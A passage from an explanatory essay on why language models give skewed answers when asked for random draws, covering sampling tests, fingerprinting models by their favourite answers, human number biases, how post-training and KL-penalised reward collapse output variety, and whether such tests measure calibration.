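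This difference may come from the tasks. When all the options are equally good, different chains of reasoning can end at different numbers, which adds some variety. When the prompt makes one option more likely, it also gives the model a reason to choose that option, so every chain can reach the same answer.

Showing a model its earlier answers brings the totals closer to the target proportions, as it does in lists, but the answers are no longer independent. Foster had models make ten choices in a row, with their previous choices visible. In the 50/50 condition, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas only about 12 of 48 random sequences would. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern with digits. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its previous answers, it came reasonably close to equal shares but tended to avoid digits it had just given.

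Supplying randomness from outside the model was the most effective remedy. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for one of seven colours. Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and named the colour whose part contained the number. With this method, all the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a bell curve. When Foster gave the models a random-number tool, Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. A perfect sampler would have averaged about 2.5 in so few calls. The models can therefore turn a random number into a correct draw, but they don't produce good random numbers themselves.

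### Skews as fingerprints

A model's favourite answers are stable enough over time to identify it, so asking on different days is unlikely to give a user a fairer draw. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these answers to address the problem that customers can't easily tell whether a provider has replaced the model they pay for with a cheaper one.

Bruckner sent ten short requests, including ones for a random number, a random city and a coin flip, to 165 models in four languages. Most models received each request 30 times in each language, with reasoning turned off. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers in total. In the median case, a model's most common answer made up 71% of its responses. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

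To test stability, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared their distributions, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The median distance was 0.075 between two halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. When a check based on these distances is set to reject genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, both error rates are 7.3%. Bruckner also looked for signs that providers were replaying stored answers and found none. This doesn't rule out stored answers for Żatuchin's lottery tickets, which came from other services, but it makes them a less likely explanation for the general pattern.

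A single long list of numbers is usually enough to identify the model that wrote it. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single response. They trained a classifier to tell which of 51 models had written each list, and it was right 92.7% of the time. If the draws were fair, the list would contain no information about its source and the classifier could only guess.

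Models also have favourite answers to requests that don't mention chance, such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", which Parikh (2026) used in *Forty Questions*. Forty one-word answers were enough to identify the right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases. When Parikh questioned 14 of the models again, several weeks to three months later, their favourite answers were the same for 89% of the questions. Parikh also found that a provider selling access to Llama 4 Maverick was actually running Gemma 4.

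### Which property the tests measured

The sampling tests show that current models have poor sampling fidelity in independent calls without an outside source of randomness. Foster's results are the strongest evidence because the prompt gave all the probabilities and the answer was a single letter. The fingerprinting studies also show that the skews persist, but they compare models with each other, not with a fair draw.

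None of these experiments tested text calibration, which would require comparing the models' answers with how people's writing continues. GPT-4o's 78% for the number 42 is far from a fair draw, but the table doesn't show how often 42 follows such a request in text.

The marble task comes closest to testing confidence calibration, since one could read a model's probability for red as a forecast of the marble's colour. But Lovering and colleagues measured only the token probabilities, and testing the model's judgement would also require asking it for the chance of drawing red.

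## Why training does not produce fair draws

Neither stage of training rewards fair draws. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text, much of which comes from people, who are bad at choosing at random. In the second stage, each score applies to a single answer, so it doesn't reward a fair spread across many answers. The first stage helps explain which answers models prefer, while the second seems to explain most of the size of the skew.

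### People's favourite numbers and sides

When psychologists ask people for an arbitrary number, they often choose 7. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, almost three times the share a fair draw would give it. Among people asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% chose 27, but only 15.5% of those asked for a number in the seventies chose 77.

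Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people choose 7 because they want an answer that seems spontaneous. On their account, 7 is the only digit that fits, because 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is the midpoint, and the rest belong to the familiar groups 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9. They thought 77 was unpopular because it looks too obvious. These explanations are conjectures, but the preference for 7 is well established. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array* found it again among Japanese participants, who may also like 7 because it is a lucky number in Japan.

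The pattern changes when people produce a series of numbers. *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014) reports that adults who choose repeatedly from 1 to 10 favour small numbers, while children favour large ones. One possible reason for the adults' bias, according to *Unravelling the small number bias* (Mingolo, Prpic and colleagues, 2025), is that small numbers are more common in daily life. Another is that people's attention leans towards the left end of an imagined number line.

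With coins, the favourite is heads. The figure of about 80% for people comes from experiments by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, which Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite. In those experiments, 87% of imagined sequences began with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% still did when the instructions mentioned tails first.

A model that accurately predicts what such people write will reproduce their preferences, because giving each option an equal probability would increase its log loss. But training text also contains the results of real dice and the output of computer programs, so a good predictor should produce a skewed distribution when a person is choosing and a nearly uniform one when a program prints the output of a random number generator. The words "pick a random number" don't always make clear which kind of source the number will come from.

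### How far text explains the skew

Base models have some of these preferences in a mild form. West and Potts found that 7 was already the most common answer of the base model they tested. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that 7 was the most likely number between 1 and 10 for 11 of 16 base models. These models also gave the lowest and highest numbers in a range only 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between, which fits the idea that people avoid endpoints.

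In base models, this skew is about as large as one would expect from human text. On the range from 1 to 10, the median base model had a total variation distance of 0.19 from a fair draw. People's preference for 7 puts them at least 0.18 from a fair draw on the digits 0 to 9. The median post-trained model was 0.74 away, far more than the skew in people's choices can explain.

Coin flips fit this explanation less well. Jang and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral were only 0.05 and 0.11 from a fair coin, whereas people who choose heads 80% of the time are 0.30 away. Perhaps people favour heads less in ordinary writing than in the laboratory. The researchers also showed the base models three worked examples before each request, which may have affected the results.

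Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched training text for the source of another bias, the tendency to switch between heads and tails too often. People switch about 60% of the time, and models often exceed this. The researchers found no lists of ten or more flips written as H and T in 500,000 web documents and 500,000 Wikipedia documents. In 115,000 documents from a statistics forum, they found 13 lists with 161 flips in total. Sequences of these letters elsewhere came mostly from computer code, where H usually followed H.

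The models were not reproducing memorised lists either. When a model was given the start of a list it had written earlier, its new continuation matched the old one on about half the flips, as it would by chance. The bias also appeared in requests unrelated to coins. When Llama 3.1 assigned patients to treatment or control, it switched groups 80% of the time, although such sequences in clinical text switch only about a third of the time.

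Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the models generalise from a broader learned idea of randomness. This idea could come from text, such as the way people write about chance, but that is harder to check than whether a corpus contains lists of flips. They suggest that the preference for heads comes from the fixed order of the phrase "heads or tails". But models don't respond to word order as people do. At a high temperature, Qwen began 47% of its lists with heads when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91% when it mentioned tails first.

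### Rewards for single answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If the scoring program is trained on people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

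The basic goal of reinforcement learning is to make the average reward as high as possible. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer, the average is

Σ π(y) R(y)

Suppose a user asks for a die roll and each of the six faces earns a reward of 1. A model that gives each face a sixth of the time averages a reward of 1, but so does a model that always answers "3" or uses any other mix, so the goal doesn't favour an even mix. If "3" earned 1.1 instead, the even mix would average about 1.02, while always answering "3" would average 1.1, the highest average possible.

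Human raters have the same problem. A rater who sees the answer "3" can't tell whether the model would have given it to everyone else, and has no reason to mark it down.

Equally good answers can also drift apart during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between the probabilities of two answers i and j changes in an idealised case:

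d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose a model asked for a coin flip says heads 50% of the time, says tails 30% and refuses 20%. Heads and tails each earn 1 and a refusal earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and heads and tails each have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is positive, so training makes heads more likely relative to tails even though they earn the same reward.

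Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is unavoidable even among answers with equal rewards. Their equation supports this only if some other answer gets a lower reward, because if every answer got the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. In practice there is nearly always such an answer, for example a refusal or a reply in the wrong format. In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a grid with four equally rewarding regions, and a standard training method put most of the probability on one region.

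### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its starting point, which here is the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which grows as the new probabilities π(y) depart from the base model's probabilities π₀(y). The goal becomes to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible distribution step by step. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation introduces a constant λ for that condition. It then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

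R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into one constant, Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The best distribution is therefore the base model's, with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

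In the die example, suppose the base model is fair and one face has a reward 0.1 higher than the other five. At β = 0.02, the factor for that face is e^(0.1/0.02) = e^5, or about 148.4, times the factor for each of the others. Its probability is 148.4 / (148.4 + 5), or about 97%.

| β | Probability of the face that earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.2% |
| 0.05 | 59.6% |
| 0.02 | 96.7% |
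| 0.01 | 99.98% |

A strong penalty keeps the die close to fair, but with a weak one, even a tiny difference in reward makes one number almost certain to come up. Such differences are hard to avoid because a scoring program trained on ratings is unlikely to give all six answers exactly the same score.

If the rewards for heads and tails are exactly equal, the factors cancel and the model keeps the base model's probabilities, whether or not they are fair. If the base model produces heads 80% of the time, the trained model will too. To make this coin fair at β = 0.02, the reward for tails would have to be about 0.028 higher than the reward for heads (0.02 × ln 4). The rewards would have to correct for the base model's skew, which a rater cannot see from single answers. If the reward for heads were 0.1 higher instead, the probability of heads would rise from 80% to 99.8%.

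The formula describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent this ideal, and predicts that a small β will push it towards a few valid answers even when all valid answers receive the same reward. Suppose the base model gives heads 45%, tails 45% and nonsense 10%. One possible trained model gives heads and tails equally often but still produces 1% nonsense, while another always says heads. The second is much further from the base model, but its average reward is 0.01 higher, so it has the better total score whenever β is below about 0.014.

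### From what comes next to what to say

This training changes what the model's probabilities mean. A base model's distribution predicts what comes next in a text, whereas post-training shapes the distribution to choose responses that earn a high score. People drew this distinction in 2023 when discussing GPT-4, whose token probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after post-training.

Wagner and Abend's point about best guesses applies here too. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 80% to 20%. A base model whose training text reflects that evidence may give A a probability of 80%, but a helpful assistant should say A every time or, better, "probably A". The probability of the word "A" can then approach 100% without the model treating A as any more likely to be true.

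The same change is harmful when the user wants a random draw. If "heads" is even a slightly better reply than "tails", the best policy is to say "heads" every time, just as with a factual answer. A token probability of 0.96 for heads can therefore result simply from training that favours one acceptable reply.

### Base models against post-trained models

If post-training causes most of the skew, a base model should draw more fairly than its post-trained version. Jang and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven choices among five options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the targets.

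| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were better on average, but they were not good samplers. All three failed on both uneven five-way targets, with distances between 0.30 and 0.37. One target was 50/20/10/10/10, and a model that chose evenly among the five options would have scored 0.30, matching the best base model. Some of the base models' success on even targets may therefore come from spreading their answers widely whatever the request. They did better on the 70/30 choice, scoring 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.20 for an even split.

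The two versions also received different prompts, since only the base models saw worked examples. To rule out the prompts as the cause, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's internal numbers from those of its post-trained version, then added varying amounts of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Because the prompt and everything else stayed the same, this is the best evidence that post-training itself causes the loss.

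Additional training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not on instructions, and scored 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of the base model it started from.

The developers of OLMo 2 published a version of the model after each stage of post-training, so Jang and colleagues could track the loss as it grew.

| Version of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the targets |
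|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that software can check | 0.442 |

Gu and colleagues found the same change directly in the token probabilities of the OLMo 3 models and Qwen3-8B. The post-trained version of Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits.

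Post-training can also replace the base model's favourite number instead of strengthening it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than a fair share when asked for a number from 1 to 30, but the post-trained version chose it almost every time. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, while its post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never chose 17. The reward formula allows such changes because a modest difference in reward can outweigh the base model's preference. But nobody outside the companies can check whether that happened, because their post-training data is not public.

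Post-trained models also avoid round numbers. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, the base models picked multiples of 10 about 92% as often as a fair draw would, and the post-trained models almost never picked them. Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices doesn't include this habit, so its source is unclear.

Whether post-training seems to help also depends partly on how researchers score invalid answers. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) compared three more pairs of base and post-trained models and found that post-training usually reduced the variety of answers. Post-training still slightly raised the share of targets for which a model's draws passed a statistical test. Base models sometimes gave values outside the allowed range, and post-training made this rarer. Discarding such values before scoring therefore makes base models look better.

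### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers often call the loss of variety "mode collapse". Sinha and colleagues trace the term to an earlier kind of image generator that kept producing the same few types of picture. In late 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's models began applying the term to language models. They noticed that text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer to a question every time, and that it gave 97 far more often than other numbers when asked for a random number up to 100. The answers from an older base model, davinci, were spread fairly evenly, though 42 came up slightly more often.

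They blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had probably not used it for text-davinci-002. The company had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers. In early 2023, others tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, and found that it did not collapse onto 97. Across several prompts, the base model did not consistently give the most varied answers. The testers suggested that reinforcement learning might do less harm than fine-tuning, because it penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. However, they used only a handful of prompts, and how much the penalty protects against collapse depends on β, as the die example shows.

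Later comparisons show that the skew can appear without reinforcement learning. The developers of Mistral v0.3 describe it as fine-tuned without RLHF, yet its average distance more than doubled. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning alone added 0.085 to the distance, while the final stage of reinforcement learning added 0.031. West and Potts found that a model with only supervised fine-tuning drew less fairly than its base model, but more fairly than versions with further training.

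Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so its effect needs a different explanation. If the training data contains a request for a random number with only one example answer, the model can lower its log loss by assigning all the probability to that answer. Most other examples also have a single answer for each question, and the model may learn from them to concentrate its probability on one answer in general. Researchers have not yet separated these two effects. Comparing the OLMo 2 stages also can't show how much each training method contributes, because each stage started from a model that the previous one had changed.

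## Requests that do not say which distribution is wanted

A test of sampling fidelity needs a target distribution, but most requests to chatbots don't specify one. A request is underspecified if it has several acceptable answers and doesn't specify how often the model should give each. For example, if someone asks for the name of a city, "Paris" and "Nairobi" are both acceptable, but the request doesn't specify a probability for either.

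### From one right answer to many

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by the kind of variety a user would want. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variety would be a mistake, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice" belongs to a separate category for random choices, and other categories cover creative writing and advice, where answers can't be checked against a key. The paper's central claim is that sameness is a fault in some categories but desirable in others. The categories seem to match ordinary judgement, since eleven people who used them to compare pairs of responses mostly agreed with eleven who didn't. However, the categories specify only whether answers should differ, not how often each should come up.

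Adding that question gives a scale like this one.

| Request | Acceptable answers | How often each should come up |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | One | Every time |
| "Choose A, B, C or D, each with equal probability" | Four | 25% each, as stated |
| "Flip a coin" | Two | 50% each, by convention |
| "Name a city" | Thousands | Not specified |
| "Pick a name for a character" | Thousands, though some fit the story better | Not specified |
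| "Recommend a restaurant" | Any that suits the user, though some may be better | Not specified |

The coin is a borderline case because nearly everyone who asks for a flip has a fair coin in mind, so 50/50 is a reasonable target even though the request doesn't mention it. Yet Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argue that a request for random flips has no single correct answer. The model should make heads and tails equally likely if the aim is to match a fair coin, but if the aim is to match the way people produce random sequences, it should copy their habits, including switching between heads and tails too often. A fair coin gives TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT equally often, about once in every 256 sets of eight flips, but most people think TTHTHHTH looks more random, so a novelist who needs a convincing run of flips might want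 that one.

### Four possible targets

An open request such as "Name a country" has at least four possible target distributions. A model could give every valid answer equally often, give each answer as often as people do, give each in proportion to how common the thing is in the world, or give the single best answer every time. These targets can differ greatly, for example in how often the answer would be the United States.

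| Target | Share naming the United States |
|---|---|
| Every country equally often | About 0.5% |
| In proportion to population | About 4% |
| As often as American students name it | 66% |
| The best answer every time | 0% or 100% |

The 66% comes from lists that US undergraduates wrote around 2004. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared those lists with the answers of 105 language models, which named the United States in only 2 of 820 answers. That is close to the share it would get if every country were named equally often, but only by coincidence, because one country made up 31% of the models' answers. "As often as people do" is also an incomplete specification, because the students mostly named their own country, and students in Brazil or Japan would presumably produce a different target.

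Each target suits some users. A teacher assigning countries for school projects wants every country to have the same chance. A quiz-show writer predicting contestants' answers wants to know how often people give each answer, and a programmer inventing passenger records to test airline software wants real-world frequencies. A traveller who asks for one suggestion wants a good one, and doesn't care what the model tells anyone else. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models to write out probabilities for 300 US airports as travel destinations. People's actual choices are the obvious target there, since equal shares would send as many travellers to a small regional airport as to Atlanta.

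All of these users could type "Name a country", so a model given only that prompt has to assume which distribution is wanted or ask.

### Equal shares of what?

Equal shares depend on how the options are divided up, so they are not clearly a neutral choice. Suppose one country has a single city and another has nine, and a model has to pick a city. If it gives all ten cities an equal chance, it picks the lone city 10% of the time. If it first picks a country, with equal chances, and then a city within that country, again with equal chances, it picks the lone city 50% of the time and each of the other nine about 5.6% of the time.

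Philosophers know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours one over another. It also arises with numbers, as when a user asks for a random square with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half the squares will have sides shorter than 1 cm. If every area up to 4 cm² is equally likely, only a quarter will, because a square with 1 cm sides has an area of 1 cm².

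The division can also change how repetitive a model seems. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories and calculated the chance that two characters from the same set of stories shared a name. They compared several ways of reducing it. In one, the model drafted several sets of names and a program rejected those with overused names. In another, a reviewing program sent stories back when a name had come up too often. If full names are compared, so that "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" count as different, the chance was about 0.4% with drafting and 1.0% with reviewing. If only first names are compared, it was 1.0% and 1.1%, so drafting had almost no advantage.

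### A guess or a draw

Some requests also leave open whether the user wants a guess or a draw, the difference that Wagner and Abend illustrate with their biased coin. Suppose a bag holds 70 red marbles and 30 blue ones, and someone takes one out without showing it. If a model says "red" in a share q of cases, the chance that it is right is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The chance of guessing correctly rises steadily with q, the probability of answering "red", so the best guesser says "red" every time. Someone who wants the model to simulate draws from the bag needs a lower q, equal to the bag's share of red.

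| Share of "red" answers | Right as a guess | Total variation distance from a 70/30 draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 85% | 64% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

Psychologists call the 70% strategy probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes it as a well-known example of apparently irrational behaviour, because always choosing the more common option would be right more often. The same behaviour is exactly right when the task is to draw a random sample from the distribution.

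Lovering and colleagues' marble sentences could be asking for the most likely colour or for probabilities that match the proportions. In one example, a character called Tommy has grabbed a marble from a set of 98 blue and 99 red, and the model has to supply its colour. Always saying "red" is right 50.25% of the time and matching the proportions 50.00%, so GPT-4o, which gave red a probability of 99.7%, was following almost exactly the best strategy for guessing. A model that always picks the larger number may therefore be guessing the colour well, although the post-trained models had instructions to match the numbers.

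A near-certain answer also doesn't show that a model has false beliefs about the coin or the bag. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) used a chain of prompts to infer what models assume about coins. GPT-4o's answers implied a coin that almost always lands the same way, but the paper attributed this to the chain of prompts rather than to a belief that coins are biased. Models differed widely on the coin, yet all of them gave varied answers when asked how long a person of a given age would live.

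### When the order of the options matters

Guessing can't explain why a model's answer would change with the order of the options. Mentioning blue before red doesn't change the marbles in the bag, the best guess, the equal shares or the frequencies of the colours in the world. When purple came first, GPT-4o-mini favoured it over white regardless of the counts, so it was not following any of these targets.

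Imitating people may be an exception, since word order also sways people who imagine coin flips. But a user would have to want the model to imitate this habit, and models such as Qwen don't reliably do so.

The order of the options also matters when the prompt gives no odds. Foster had models play a game in which two players each choose a letter and the winner depends on whether the letters match. Six models that reasoned before choosing picked the letter listed first 61% to 82% of the time. Some of the commercial models gave only 60 replies, so a rate of 61% could be luck, but Gemma 4's 66% and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's 82% each come from 912 replies.

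When the prompt prescribed the odds, the same six models chose the first letter 47% to 50% of the time. Several of these models always picked the likelier letter, which came first in half the prompts, so their average would be close to 50% in any case. The result therefore doesn't show that stating the odds fixes the problem.

### Repetitive answers to open requests

Models' answers to open requests are much more repetitive than they would be under most of the candidate targets. Parikh sent most of the 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, with an instruction to reply in one word. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "Sahara" 99% of the deserts. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. For "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit doesn't explain this repetition, because "oak"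 still came first in 95% of replies without it.

The models' answers aren't spread evenly across the options, and they don't match people's answers either. In 20 categories with data on people, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers, but only 36% of people's first answers. "Oak" was the first tree named by 31% of people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it came up in only 3 of 828 model answers. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because people listed as many examples as they could while each model gave one at a time.

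Nor were the models simply giving the most common word. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92%. If the models had chosen among their own answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourites would have averaged 12% of the answers instead of 63%. (This isn't a test of text calibration, which depends on how text continues after "Name a vegetable", not on how often the word appears in general.)

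Of the possible targets, the single best answer fits these results most easily. "Oak" is a good reply for anyone who needs one familiar tree, and it does that person no harm if the model gives the same reply every time. It is less clear why "serendipity" would be the best word.

Names in fiction are a less artificial case, since writers ask chatbots for stories. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' experiment, a model's most common name made up more than a fifth of its named characters on average. "Elara" was among the two most common names in all four languages they tested. The frequencies of names in the stories don't match how often parents choose them. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most popular in the official records. In French, "Leo" was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only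 0.7% of the births.

Asking models for variety often leads them to repeat different answers. When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, new favourites appeared, such as "Hemlock" for one Gemma model. In the English stories, the share of characters whose first names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models began to invent names. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they gave 12 different answers, up from 4 for the plain request, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

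Models may not follow a distribution even when the request describes it. In early 2026, *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* (Smith) asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a randomly selected male name 100 times and got "Marcus" every time. A longer prompt asked models to imagine all the female names in history, from every culture, as a "flat, uniform distribution" and to choose one at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" in all 105 calls. With the shorter prompt, its most common answers had included Emma, Sophia and Sarah. Smith suggests that the longer prompt led the model to choose a name that signals diversity.

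Longer answers are harder to compare, because two texts can share a subject and a style without sharing an idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, across more than 70 models, responses to real open-ended requests were similar both between models and between repeated calls to the same model. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The metaphors supposedly formed two clusters, one with time as a river and the other with time as a weaver.

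Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They point out that the original work has no human comparison and that its automatic similarity score overstates repetition, because 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas still passed its threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models, they found many different comparisons instead of two clusters, and they found that better prompts increased variety. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and 80.5% of the new responses still compared it to a river, so the repetition in this example largely remains.

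### The restaurant that everyone hears about

Repetition of this kind rarely bothers the person who receives the answer, and *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this is why it persists. Post-training improves the default answer each user sees, while the loss of variety is visible only across many answers. A small test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues fits this account. Three readers made blind comparisons between ordinary stories and ones whose names came from the drafting method. In 8 of 12 pairs, a majority found the names in one story more natural. The majority favored the more varied drafting method in 6 of those 8 pairs, a result that chance could easily produce.

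Lovering and colleagues' restaurant example shows how the same repetition could do harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot where to eat in a city with 200 equally good restaurants. If it spreads its recommendations evenly, each restaurant gets about five of them. If it always names the same restaurant, perhaps for a reason as arbitrary as its name, that one gets all 1,000. The other 199 lose business, and customers are turned away once the favourite is full.

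The argument relies on the restaurants being equally good. If one is clearly better, recommending them all equally often sends almost everyone somewhere worse. Even if they are equally good, a fair share depends on how we count the options. If a chain has nine branches and its only rival has one, the rival's fair share of recommendations is 10% when we count branches and 50% when we count businesses. A chatbot could also send people to different places without choosing at random, by asking where they are and what they like to eat and recommending somewhere that suits them.

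None of this justifies a model favouring an option because of its name, but it makes the target distribution harder to identify than in the marble problems, where the numbers in the prompt determine it. In the restaurant example, the main argument for an even spread is that it serves the other restaurants, whose interests the person asking about dinner may not share.

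## The argument that random-draw tests are misuse

One can argue that a model that nearly always answers "heads" when asked to flip a coin may be useless for settling a bet, but it hasn't made a wrong judgement, so its skew doesn't show that its confidence is unreliable. Similarly, a chatbot that always recommends the same restaurant may be unfair to the others without being wrong about any of them. This defence has several parts, one of which came up in an online discussion of GPT-4's mistakes.

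### A test that any forecaster fails

The essay *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* argues that some famous errors in human reasoning are weak evidence of irrationality, because GPT-4 makes them too, even though it works with probabilities. In one test, the author asked GPT-4 which of two American cities had more people and how confident it was. Its average confidence over 34 pairs was 73.3%, but it was right about only 18 (52.9%). The author says that one trick for getting this result is to choose cities of similar rank.

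A commenter objected that GPT-4 had been very well calibrated before post-training. The author replied that post-training had worsened its calibration on one test, which didn't imply that its calibration was worse on other questions. To support this, the author showed how to design a test on which almost any forecaster who doesn't know everything will look badly calibrated.

Let P(q) be the probability the forecaster gives to a claim q. The tester collects all the false claims that the forecaster considers more likely than not:

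W = {q : P(q) > 0.5 and q is false}

For each claim in W, the tester asks whether the claim or its negation is true. The forecaster picks the claim every time, with confidence above 50%, and is always wrong, so the hit rate is 0%.

Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 1,000 claims and 800 of them are true. It is perfectly calibrated on the full set. With the same probabilities, it will appear overconfident to a tester who keeps only the 200 false claims and underconfident to one who keeps only the 800 true claims.

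Even someone who reasons perfectly will have claims in W. Before two flips of a fair coin, a sensible person gives a 75% probability to the claim that the result won't be heads followed by tails. If the result is heads followed by tails, that claim belongs in W. If it is anything else, a similar claim about that result belongs there instead.

The author concluded that it makes no sense to call a system calibrated or uncalibrated without naming a set of questions. Nobody in the thread used this point to defend skewed coin flips, or called random draws a misuse of the model. The author had even used draws as evidence of bias. GPT-4's five lists of 100 coin flips switched between heads and tails 60.8% of the time, which the author took as a sign of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that heads is "due" after a run of tails.

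Another commenter rejected that kind of inference for a different reason, arguing that GPT-4 predicts human text, so a biased completion may only show that the text is biased. The commenter wanted to know whether GPT-4 would predict "sleek" twice as often as "fluffy" if it had seen "cats are sleek" twice as often as "cats are fluffy" in training, which would be a test of text calibration. The author answered that imitation alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 does well on a law school entrance exam that most people would do badly on, yet gets a simple probability puzzle wrong, as most people do.

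### The argument and its two versions

The defence of skewed coins combines the author's point about question sets with a claim about tools:

1. Calibration is a relation between probability judgements and the truth.
2. It holds only relative to a set of questions.
3. For a tool, the set that matters is its intended use, meaning the tasks for which people build it, offer it and normally use it.
4. Random draws fall outside that set, or they are not judgements at all.

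Therefore, a skewed coin is no evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

"Calibration" here must mean confidence calibration. If it meant sampling fidelity, the first premise would be false and a skewed coin would obviously be miscalibration.

The fourth premise contains two different reasons to ignore coin flips. In the scope version, random draws could count towards a model's calibration, but they don't because nobody builds assistants to make them. They would count if a company sold a language model as a coin-flipping service. In the judgement version, "heads" is neither true nor false as an answer to "flip a coin", so there is nothing to score, whatever the company sells. The judgement version needs only the first premise, so someone can accept it while rejecting all the argument's claims about question sets and intended use.

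### Whether a token probability is a degree of belief

A critic can agree that calibration concerns judgements but argue that a model's token probabilities are its judgements. If GPT-4o's 99.7% for a red marble is a degree of belief, it is far too high, since only 99 of the 197 marbles in the bag are red.

The Brier score shows how bad. If the chance of red is p and someone's credence in red is c, the expected squared error is

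p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

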